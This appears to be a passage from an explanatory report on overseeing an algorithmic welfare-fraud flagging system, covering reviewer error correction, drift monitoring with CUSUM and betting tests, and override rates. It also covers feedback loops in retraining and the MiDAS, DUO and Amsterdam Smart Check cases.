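De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. At Jobindex, managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the gender balance varied from month to month. They also found that the balance improved as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the gender ratio was 0.687 for the candidates they saw in search results and 0.813 for those they contacted.

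In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. These were small workshops meant to produce ideas for better software, so they don't establish a safe caseload. The benefits office could find one by planting errors at different workloads and seeing when reviewers start to miss more of them.

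Faas and colleagues also cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which they may lack when exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. These conditions come from a theoretical argument, but the hotline shows why the first two matter. Hotline staff could dismiss a "mandatory" call if a supervisor agreed, and they had access to the records that contradicted the score.

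The benefits office should let reviewers reopen a claim without permission from the team that runs the system. That team has an interest in good results, so it shouldn't choose the files, set the reviewers' targets or decide whether they keep their jobs. The Joint Research Centre's researchers interviewed 13 professionals from their experiment and found that they generally put their employer's view ahead of challenging its practices. Thirteen people are too few to represent two professions, but the same pressure probably affects reviewers.

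De-Arteaga and colleagues cite one study in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. The effect presumably depends on what they have to account for. A reviewer whose manager asks about every override, but never about agreement with the system, has reason to agree. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) announces the Joint Research Centre's findings. It recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and giving them clearer guidance on when to override, though the experiment didn't test either measure.

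### Correcting the figures for reviewers' mistakes

Even independent reviewers make mistakes, and these can badly distort an estimate when wrongful claims are rare. Suppose the office takes a random sample of 1,000 from all its applications, of which 2% are wrongful. As in the example of the two readers, each reviewer catches 80% of wrongful claims and mistakes 2% of rightful ones for wrongful. On average, one reviewer marks 16 of the 20 wrongful claims and 19.6 of the 980 rightful ones as wrongful. The reported rate is then 3.56%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the claims marked as wrongful are rightful.

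The office can correct the rate if it knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake. Let p be the true share of wrongful claims, s the share of wrongful claims that reviewers catch, and f the share of rightful claims that they condemn. The share they report, q, is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The right-hand side equals f + (s − f) × p. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by s − f gives

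p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With the office's figures, p = (0.0356 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.02, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The formula fails if s equals f, because the reviewers are then no better than chance. It can give a negative answer if the reported rate is below f, which means the sample is too small or the office has f wrong.

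Reviewers' mistakes affect flagged and unflagged files differently. These are the results if the reviewers examined every application:

| | True figures | Deferential reviewers who see the flags | Blind reviewers (s = 80%, f = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims among 5,000 flagged files | 800 | 1,180 | 724 |
| Wrongful claims among 95,000 unflagged files | 1,200 | 949 | 2,836 |
| Share of wrongful claims the system flagged | 40% | 55% | 20% |

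The blind reviewers would report that 2.99% of unflagged claims are wrongful, but the true rate is 1.26%. They misjudge only 2% of rightful claims as wrongful, but the unflagged files include 93,800 rightful claims, so these errors inflate the reported rate. The office's draft standard allows 1.5%, so unless the office corrects the figure, it could spend money fixing a system that already meets the standard.

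Applying the formula separately to flagged and unflagged files recovers the true numbers for the blind reviewers, but not for the deferential ones, whose error rates change with the flag. For deferential reviewers, the office would have to learn a separate set of error rates for each group of files. Blinding therefore simplifies the correction as well as making the judgements more independent.

The estimate depends much more on f than on s. If the correct rate and f are both 2%, but the office believes f is 1%, it gets a corrected rate of 3.2%. If it believes f is 3%, it gets 0.7%. Errors in s matter less. If the office believes that reviewers catch 70% of wrongful claims when they catch 80%, it gets 2.3%, and if it believes they catch 90%, it gets 1.8%.

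The rate f is also easier to estimate. In the sample of 1,000, the office can fully investigate all 36 or so files that the reviewer condemned, by interviewing claimants and checking documents with employers. It would find that about 20 were rightful claims. Dividing 20 by the 980 or so rightful claims in the sample gives an f of about 2%. These investigations also protect people from losing money because of one reviewer's mistake, and they keep such mistakes out of any data that developers later use for retraining.

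Once the office has investigated those files, it doesn't need f to estimate the true rate. It has about 16 confirmed wrongful claims, and if reviewers catch 80% of wrongful claims, the sample must contain about 16/0.8 = 20. This method is also more precise. If s is known exactly, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1 percentage point, compared with 1.5 using the formula.

Estimating s is harder, because the four wrongful claims the reviewer missed are among 964 files that passed. If the office fully investigated 200 of those files, it would find fewer than one of the four on average. Planting files is more practical. With 200 planted wrongful claims, spread over a year so that reviewers don't notice them, the office could estimate s to within about 5.5 percentage points.

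The planted claims must be as hard to spot as real ones. If the office copies them all from confirmed flags, they will be the kind of wrongful claim that the system can detect, and reviewers may find those easier too. The estimate of s would then be too high, and the office would underestimate how many cases it misses. The office can reduce this selection bias in the test of the reviewers by including claims found in other ways, such as through random samples and tip-offs.

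Another way to learn the error rates, without any known answers, is to have three people judge the same files. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, from three passes to three condemnations. The shares of files with each pattern add up to 100%, so seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns, which are the true rate and each reader's s and f. The office can solve for all seven if the readers do better than chance and their mistakes are unrelated. If the same missing document misleads all three, the calculation will count their shared mistake as correct.

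Reviewers' error rates can also differ between groups of claimants. Suppose 2% of claims are wrongful in both group A and group B, but reviewers wrongly condemn 2% of rightful claims in group A and 4% in group B, perhaps because group B's documents are more often in another language. The reviewers will then report 3.56% of claims as wrongful in group A and 5.52% in group B. If the office corrects both figures with the average value of f, which is 2.4%, it gets 1.5% and 4.0%, so the correction widens the false gap between the groups. To avoid this, the office has to investigate enough condemned files from each group to estimate f separately, and plant wrongful claims from both groups in case s differs as well.

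## Tracking results over time

The benefits office can learn from one round of review how its system performed on one set of applications, but that result may be out of date within months. The office therefore has to repeat the review and decide which changes in its figures are real. That is difficult when wrongful claims are rare and a month's sample contains only one or two of them.

### What changes after launch

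The applicants may change. If a large factory closes, the office may receive thousands of claims from people with irregular earnings, who were rare in the system's training data. The office can notice this quickly because the applications themselves look different.

A change in fraud methods is harder to notice. Suppose people who make false claims learn that a recent change of address attracts attention, and start giving old addresses. Their applications now resemble honest ones, so the scores look normal while the system misses more wrongful claims. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) added artificial changes to a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and tested a monitor that used no outcomes. The monitor detected every change that affected the mix of transactions but missed changes in fraud that did not, which no monitor can detect without outcomes.

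Outcomes often arrive late. Solozobov calls the wait a "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make, and in medicine it can last years. A lender has to wait for borrowers to repay or default, but the benefits office can shorten the blind period by having reviewers check a random sample of last month's files.

Delays in discovering errors can also make a system seem to improve. Suppose 100 wrongful payments go out every month, and tip-offs and tax records expose 40 of them within two months and 80 within six. In July, the office knows of 80 wrongful payments from January but only 40 from May, so wrongful payments seem to have halved. The office should compare May's count after two months with January's count after two months.

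The system and the staff change as well. A supplier may update the model, a manager may move the threshold, and officials may come to trust the flags more or less. If the office doesn't record the dates of these changes, it will struggle to explain a later jump in its results.

### What to record each period

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Missed cases and wrong refusals, by group | Random samples, weighted and corrected for reviewers' mistakes |
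| Delays from wrong flags, by group | All flagged files |
| Overrides, with the official's reasons | Decisions on flagged files |
| Reviewers' agreement and the share of planted errors they catch | Files with two readers, and planted files |
| Entitled applicants who received the correct amount within 15 working days | Payment records and the random samples |

Each figure should appear with the number of files it is based on, the model version, the threshold and the version of the review standard. Software can help staff follow these figures. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that calculates fairness measures as decisions arrive and displays the intermediate values live, so that a person can see what is causing a change.

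People can read too much into small movements on a live display, though. Suppose the office's 100,000 applications arrive over a year, and it spreads its sample of 1,000 unflagged files evenly, at about 83 a month. If the true rate of wrongful claims among unflagged files stays at 1.26% all year, the office will find about one a month on average. But it will find none in about a third of months, and in about one month in eleven it will find three or more, a rate of at least 3.6%.

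### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. That risk applies to one test. If the office runs 12 independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

If an office tests five independent measures every month, its chance of a false alarm rises to 95%. If it instead retests all its accumulated data each month, the tests aren't independent and the calculation is different, but the risk of a false alarm still grows with each test.

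*Who Drifted* (2026) studies language model evaluation, where either the system or the judge that grades it may change. In its experiments, a standard test on a rolling window of results gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

One fix is to divide the 5% among the 12 planned tests, so that each uses a level of about 0.4%. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does this for a fixed schedule of reviews, and its method raises an alarm only if the organisation's current decision is no longer good enough, not whenever the data change. But at the stricter level, a monthly difference has to be nearly one and a half times as large to be statistically significant. Testing each month separately also ignores the combined evidence from several months, so six slightly bad months in a row might never trigger an alarm.

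### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one file to the next. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, explains a version for results that are either right or wrong. Let X be 1 if item number t is wrong and 0 if it is right. The running total B is then

B_t = max(0, B_{t−1} + X_t − r)

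The total starts at 0. Each wrong item raises it by 1 − r, where r is a small allowance, and each correct item lowers it by r. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of correct items can't offset later errors. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a limit, H.

Crowder gives a simulated example with r = 0.04 and H = 1. The true error rate is 1% for the first 100 items and 6% afterwards.

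| Items | Result | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–61 | All correct | 0 |
| 62 | Wrong | 0.96 |
| 63–122 | All correct | 0 |
| 123 | Wrong | 0.96 |
| 124–131 | All correct | 0.64 |
| 132 | Wrong | 1.60 (alarm) |

The error at item 62 was isolated, so the total fell back to zero. The errors at items 123 and 132 were close enough together to push the total past the limit, 32 items after the true error rate rose. With these settings, half of all charts give an alarm within about 30 items when the error rate is 6%, but half also give a false alarm within about 410 items when the rate is still 1%.

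To choose r, the institution picks an acceptable error rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. A good starting value is

r = ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)] / ln[p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))]

It then tries different limits in simulations until false alarms are rare enough. For an expensive electronic part with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5%, Crowder chose r = 0.0105 and H = 3, which gives an alarm when four failures occur within about 95 parts. The typical wait for a false alarm is then about 8,000 parts.

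The benefits office's draft standard also allows a 0.5% error rate for refusals, so the office could use the same settings. If the rate of wrong refusals doubled to 1%, the chart would typically take 881 files to raise an alarm. An office that reviews 100 refusals a month would take almost nine months to notice. A chart can't make up for a small sample, though the office could lower the limit or review more files.

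The office should chart only confirmed errors, because otherwise a new reviewer who rejects too many valid claims could set off the alarm. If the office samples some groups more heavily than others, the simplest approach is to keep a separate chart for each group.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that limits the chance of ever giving one, even if an auditor checks the result after every case and stops at any point. The paper explains the test as a game in which a sceptic bets pretend money that a system is unfair.

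Suppose the sceptic wants to know whether wrong flags delay group B's applications more often than group A's.

1. The sceptic starts with £1.
2. Before each round, the sceptic chooses a stake, λ, between −1 and 1, using only the results of earlier rounds.
3. The office draws one applicant from each group at random. Y is 1 for an applicant whom a wrong flag delayed and 0 for anyone else. The sceptic's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y_B − Y_A).
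4. If the money reaches £20, the sceptic concludes that the groups' delay rates differ.

If the rates are equal, the difference Y_B − Y_A averages zero, so the sceptic can't make money on average, whatever the stakes. The sceptic also can't go into debt. If more than one sceptic in 20 could reach £20 and stop, their money alone would bring the average above the £1 that each started with, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the game lasts. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most α, the target is £1/α.

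With λ fixed at 0.5, the money grows by 50% when only the group B applicant was delayed and shrinks by 50% when only the group A applicant was. At the office's actual delay rates of 9% and 3%, the money would typically take around 200 pairs to reach £20. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that starts with no stake and adjusts it as results come in, because a real auditor doesn't know the rates in advance.

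They also give a version that ignores differences below a chosen size. The office's draft standard limits the ratio instead, allowing one group's delay rate to be up to one and a half times another's. To test that, the sceptic could replace Y_A with 1.5 × Y_A and keep λ between 0 and 2/3. Reaching £20 would then take around 500 pairs, which is still easy for an office with 20,000 group B applications.

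The test can use data from an uneven sample if the auditor knows how the sample was drawn. Suppose files just below the threshold are 10.5% of each group's unflagged files but half of the files that reviewers open. Each result from those files gets a weight of 10.5/50, or 0.21, and results from the rest get 89.5/50, or 1.79. The sceptic's money is multiplied by

1 + λL(w_B × Y_B − w_A × Y_A)

where w is the weight and L is one divided by twice the largest weight, or 0.28 here. L keeps the money from going negative, but it also shrinks the stakes, so very uneven sampling makes the test slower. The office can change its sampling plan during the test, provided it sets each file's chance of selection before seeing the result and leaves no kind of file out.

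Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. The ordinary tests were occasionally faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. When they swapped a fair model for an unfair one after 400 rounds, the betting test still kept its guaranteed false-alarm rate. The test is guaranteed to find a gap eventually only if the gap persists, so it could miss one that disappears after a month.

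Restarting the game each month might catch such a problem sooner, but the 5% limit would then apply to each game separately, and the risk over 12 games could return to 46%. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) makes the general point that an auditor who restarts a test must divide the permitted error among the restarts.

### How well current monitors perform

Any monitor has to balance missed problems and delays against false alarms. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured this trade-off on simulated patients. They used a CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor to track the gap in error rates between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Each period covered 1,200 patients. In 48 runs, they made the model worse for the uninsured and Medicaid group and tried three alarm limits.

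| Alarm limit | Changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average periods between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 of 48 | 1.5 periods | 59 | 10 |
| Medium | 40 of 48 | 2.5 periods | 27 | 21 |
| High | 38 of 48 | 2.9 periods | 11 | 52 |

At the medium limit, the model scored about 3,000 patients between the change and the alarm. A bigger problem, hidden by the averages, is that the errors were concentrated in particular populations. Of the three simulated populations, one accounted for all 27 false alarms and another for seven of the eight missed changes. A limit that suits one hospital could therefore be useless at the next, so each institution needs to set its own using a period when it knows that nothing went wrong.

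In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) started a CUSUM monitor on 21 models that had just received a fairness adjustment. The monitor flagged nine within two steps because the adjustment had never brought their gap in selection rates below 10 percentage points. Five others met that limit at first and were flagged seven or eight steps into a simulated decline. The remaining seven were never flagged. The size of each decline was built into the simulation, so these counts can't show how often real models deteriorate.

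Gaps close to the permitted limit are the hardest to judge. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026), an auditor queries a model one case at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The permitted gap between groups was 5 percentage points. When a model's selection rates differed by 17 points, the auditor reached the right answer every time, using an average of 191 queries where a fixed-size test used 4,000. When the selection rates for qualified people differed by 7.5 points, 80% of audits ended without a conclusion, although a fixed test of 3,362 cases was always right. An office should decide in advance how it will handle an inconclusive result, or managers may treat it as a pass.

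The newer tests can also fail on real data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied betting-type tests to streams of real forecasts. A related detector gave an alarm in all 135 runs at every limit tried, so its alarms carried no information. The paper recommends first running the actual software on clean data and checking whether successive results depend on each other. Drawing files at random should reduce that dependence for the benefits office. The paper also found that the automatic response to the alarms caused the damage, which is a good reason to have a person investigate each alarm before anything changes.

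### When a correct warning looks wrong

Monitoring is harder when a warning prevents the event it predicts. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, and 60 of them would be readmitted without extra help. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for 80 of the 100, which prevents half of the readmissions among those 80. If the 80 are typical, 24 of them are readmitted instead of 48, along with 12 of the other 20. The hit rate is then 36% instead of 60%, and it falls further as doctors act on more of the flags. A prediction can also help cause the event it predicts, as with the borrower who defaults because of a higher interest rate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the medical example of doctors who withdraw treatment because a model predicts death.

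Checking the model only on untreated patients, 12 of 20 (60%) of whom were readmitted, is an imperfect remedy. Doctors don't choose whom to treat at random, and their choices change as they learn to trust the model, so overall accuracy among untreated patients can change even if the model doesn't.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, instead compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time, using a form of CUSUM. This works under either of two assumptions:

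- *No unrecorded reasons for treatment.* Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same other recorded features, the doctor's choice has nothing to do with what would happen without treatment.
- *Constant selection bias.* Doctors may use unrecorded information, but the distortion this causes at each level of risk stays the same. Suppose untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% have a true rate of 20%, because doctors treat the sicker ones. If that rate rises to 28%, the increase of 8 points is real, even though both figures are too low for patients in general.

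The researchers tried the method on past records of 2,434 patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and set off an alarm late that year. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and some patients may have been affected by the virus itself. The chart couldn't separate these possible causes. A second version of the model, retrained after every ten patients on data separate from the monitoring data, set off no alarm.

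Trusting a model too much makes its faults harder to find. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, when doctors treated nearly everyone above a 50% risk, a fault that mostly affected high-risk patients took much longer to detect, because hardly any of them went untreated. The chance of an alarm fell by up to 30% when staff broke the assumption of constant bias by changing their habits just as the model deteriorated.

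A hospital can avoid some of these assumptions by letting chance decide which patients get a follow-up appointment. A later paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares the options for a readmission model:

| What the hospital monitors | Assumptions if doctors choose | Assumptions if chance decides |
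|---|---|---|
| How often the model's predictions are right, overall or by subgroup | No unrecorded reasons for treatment, and every patient could get either option | Every patient could get either option |
| Whether its risk estimates are too extreme in any subgroup | No unrecorded reasons for treatment | None |

In simulations, methods that ignored the effect of treatment raised the fastest alarms in some cases and nearly the slowest in others. Among the methods that accounted for this effect, checking for overly extreme estimates was consistently the best at detecting a fault. Randomising follow-up helped only when the fault concerned patients who received it, because doctors seldom arranged follow-up otherwise. When the fault concerned patients without follow-up, randomising left fewer of them to learn from and slowed detection.

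An institution may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an experiment to find out and suggests repeating it on a new batch of cases at regular intervals, since the answer may change.

The benefits office could run into a mild form of this problem. If officials write to a flagged claimant and the claimant corrects an honest mistake, the final record shows a valid claim and the flag looks wrong. The office can avoid this by saving each application as it stood when the system scored it, and having reviewers judge that version.

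### Reading override rates

Officials in the benefits office clear 4,200 of 5,000 flags, so the override rate is 84%. Suppose a year later they clear only 3,500, or 70%. The system may have become more accurate, or tired officials may have started to uphold flags without reading the files.

If officials never clear a wrongful claim, then

override rate = (1 − hit rate) × share of wrong flags that officials clear

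where the hit rate is the true one, whatever officials decide. A better system with a hit rate of 30% gives 0.70 × 1 = 70%. An unchanged system whose officials now clear only five out of six wrong flags gives 0.84 × 5/6, which is also 70%. In the second case, the office has refused 700 people who were entitled to the money.

The override rate can't distinguish these explanations, but the office's other records can:

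| | The system improved | Officials are tired |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 70% | 70% |
| Planted wrong flags that officials clear | All | About 83% |
| Entitled people among 100 refusals that independent reviewers re-examine | None | About 47 |

Planted files are especially useful because their answers don't change. *Who Drifted* likewise uses a fixed set of cases to tell whether the system or its judge has changed. Its betting-type test gave false alarms on about 3% of unchanged streams and detected 83% to 100% of changes in the judge, depending on the type of change and the dataset.

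Written reasons and the time spent on each file can help explain a change. If officials used to give specific reasons, such as "employer confirmed the hours", and now write "checked" after two minutes, fatigue is more likely. The office should also compare rates by official and by model version. A fall that affects everyone from the day of a software update probably has a different cause from one that starts in one overworked team.

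A rise in overrides is just as ambiguous. The system may be making more mistakes, or officials may have seen so many wrong flags that they dismiss correct ones too. Roy and colleagues warn that frequent false sepsis alerts can lead clinicians to ignore genuine ones. Planted wrongful claims would reveal whether officials were dismissing correct flags, because they would start to clear those claims as well.

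Managers shouldn't set a target for the override rate. Officials could meet any target without opening a file, and the office would lose one of its few early signs that something had changed.

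## Correcting the system and its past decisions

Once the benefits office knows why its results have changed, it has to decide how much to correct. It could pay one wrongly refused claimant and change nothing else, or it could switch the system off. The right correction is usually somewhere in between, and most corrections have side effects.

### From one decision to the whole system

| Correction | Finding that calls for it | What it may break |
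|---|---|---|
| Reverse one decision | The office refused someone who was entitled | Nothing, but others with the same problem get no help |
| Repair a data source | Many errors come from the same faulty record | The model, if developers trained it on the faulty data |
| Move the threshold | Scores rank files well, but the office flags too many or too few | The balance between wrong flags and missed cases |
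| Retrain with weights or random cases | Scores rank files badly, or mean different things in different groups | Results for groups that nobody checked |
| Change the target variable | The system predicts something other than its purpose | Budgets, and comparisons with earlier results |
| Redesign the human step | Officials add errors or miss the system's | Speed, and staff may make new kinds of mistake |
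| Suspend the system | The office can't rule out serious harm while it investigates | Payments, if there is no working fallback |
| End the system | No affordable correction would make it serve its purpose | Whatever it did better than the process that replaces it |

The office doesn't have to work down the list in order. If entitled people are losing their homes, it should suspend the system first and look for the faulty record afterwards.

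Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's computer system, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, often without any official looking at the case. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why staff later reversed 6,872 of the findings in which an employee had played some part. Staff reversed 72% of these because the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The average is about $460 a week, so the data wrongly suggest that the claimant worked throughout and hid it.

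The US Department of Labor disallowed the practice. The agency now needs weekly wage figures from employers, who often don't supply them. Without them, it drops the fraud finding, so some people who did hide their earnings will go unpunished.

Moving a threshold is simpler, but it removes evidence. Suppose the benefits office finds that only 60 of its 1,000 lowest-scoring flags are wrongful claims. At its original costs of £900 for a missed case and £100 for a wrong flag, dropping those flags saves £94,000 on wrong flags and loses £54,000 on missed cases. But officials will no longer open such files, so if the share of wrongful claims among them later rises from 6% to 20%, the office will find out only by checking a random sample of them.

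A new threshold or model can't repair a faulty human step. The Dutch agency DUO pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and from 2012 to 2023 it searched for students who had not really moved out. A formula put each student in a risk category based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Staff then chose whom to visit from the list. The Dutch Ministry of Education's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), reports that the formula rated students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and that staff picked them for home visits six times as often. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that even within the low-risk category, staff picked them 1.8 times as often.

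The ministry found no sign that individual officials had discriminated on purpose. It suggests the work instructions may have contributed, for example by exempting student houses from visits. If so, training staff to be fairer would have achieved little unless the instructions also changed.

### How corrections bring selection back

When reviewers correct past decisions, they often also change the records that developers will use to train the next model. Suppose the benefits office's reviewers correct every mistake in the 5,000 flagged files. The 1,200 missed cases, which are 60% of all wrongful claims, would still be labeled legitimate. A model trained on all the files would learn not to flag similar claims, so its flags would largely repeat the old pattern and the feedback loop would continue.

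Correcting only the decisions that people challenge can make the data worse. Suppose the 700 entitled people who lost their claims because they didn't answer a letter are split evenly between groups A and B. In group A 60% appeal, and in group B 20% do. The office upholds every appeal and relabels 210 files in group A and 70 in group B. That leaves 140 false records of wrongful claims in group A and 280 in group B, which has a quarter as many applicants. Although each correction is right, together they make group B look more dishonest relative to group A.

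Overrides carry reviewers' habits into the data in a similar way. If officials tend to clear flags on salaried applicants and uphold flags on self-employed ones, a model trained on their verdicts will learn to treat self-employment as suspicious, whether or not it is. The model's outputs will then match the officials' verdicts more often, so the override rate will fall and the system will seem to have improved.

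The office can reduce the problem by adding randomly chosen files to the training data, weighted as they are in its estimates. But the 13 or so wrongful claims in a sample of 1,000 unflagged files are too few for a model to learn much from, and one unusual file in the sample would have as much influence as 95 flagged ones. The office would probably have to combine samples from several years, or sample more heavily just below the threshold.

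The office also has to set aside some randomly chosen cases for evaluation and never train the model on them. A model can partly memorise the files it learned from, so its results on those files will look too good. The office should set the evaluation cases aside before developers see any of them.

DUO's experience shows how hard it is to rebuild clean data afterwards. It has chosen students for checks at random since June 2023 and is preparing to analyse its past checks in a secure test environment. But the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) reports that DUO still does not have enough clean, reliable data to validate a new selection model.

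Whenever a reviewer changes a label, the office should record the old label, the reviewer, the evidence, and whether the file came from a flag, an appeal or a random sample. Developers need to know how the file was selected to calculate weights. The office can also use the log to find every file that an unreliable reviewer judged and replace the bad labels before the next retraining.

### Testing the corrected system

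A correction should be tested on a new random sample of cases, because developers usually choose it for its results on the cases that revealed the fault. If they try 20 versions of a model, one may look fair on those cases by luck.

The office can run the old and new systems on the same new applications while acting only on the old one's flags. Suppose each system flags 5,000 files, including 3,000 that both flag. Reviewers open a random 200 of the 2,000 files that only the old system flagged and find 10 wrongful claims. They open a random 200 of the 2,000 that only the new system flagged and find 30. The new system would therefore catch about 200 more wrongful claims (300 instead of 100 among the files that only one system flagged), with a margin of error of about 115. Reviewers can skip the files on which the systems agree, because those can't affect the difference. They would still need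 to review enough files from each group of applicants to see whom the remaining errors affect.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a correction on live welfare cases after it had appeared to work on old ones. Caseworkers in the city's welfare office screen every application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

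In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each piece of information contributed to a score. It used 15 features, including applicants' assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, but not their age, gender or nationality. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

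Developers trained Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from people whom officials had already found suspicious. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city admitted that the label was also partly a matter of opinion.

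The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures for the original model:

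| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Hit rate | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrong-flag rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the city's measure, though comparing hit rates alone would have suggested the opposite. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

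The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 applicants labelled as worth investigating. The developers adjust the weights of the other applicants in the opposite direction. This removes the link between nationality and the label from the data, whether the link came from prejudiced officials or from a real difference.

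After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in wrong-flag rates between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

In mid-2023, the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, describes an enforcement employee checking each flag before a full investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction:

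| Who was more likely to get a wrong flag? | First model, past applications | Caseworkers | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By gender | Men, by 14% | Women | Women, by 22% |
| By nationality | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Dutch | Dutch |

Smart Check also flagged more people than the old process had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Accounts differ on how direct this comparison was. According to the Pulitzer Center's story, a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results on other applicants.

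Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, since cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising it could have reduced the number of flags. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men, a rate 22% higher among 800 women would mean only 18 more people wrongly flagged, which is within the margin of error. If wrong flags were twice as common, chance would be a less convincing explanation.

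Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't state definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted another 12 months to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Arguably, the evaluation worked as it should. The city measured its caseworkers as well as its model, which is rare. It tried the model on a limited number of applicants and stopped when the results were bad. Many agencies have used worse systems for years without checking them.

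The project's critics think the city should never have piloted it. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave unfairness towards smaller groups, such as migrant women. The result for parents suggests his worry was reasonable. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reports that a Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism has since advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether.

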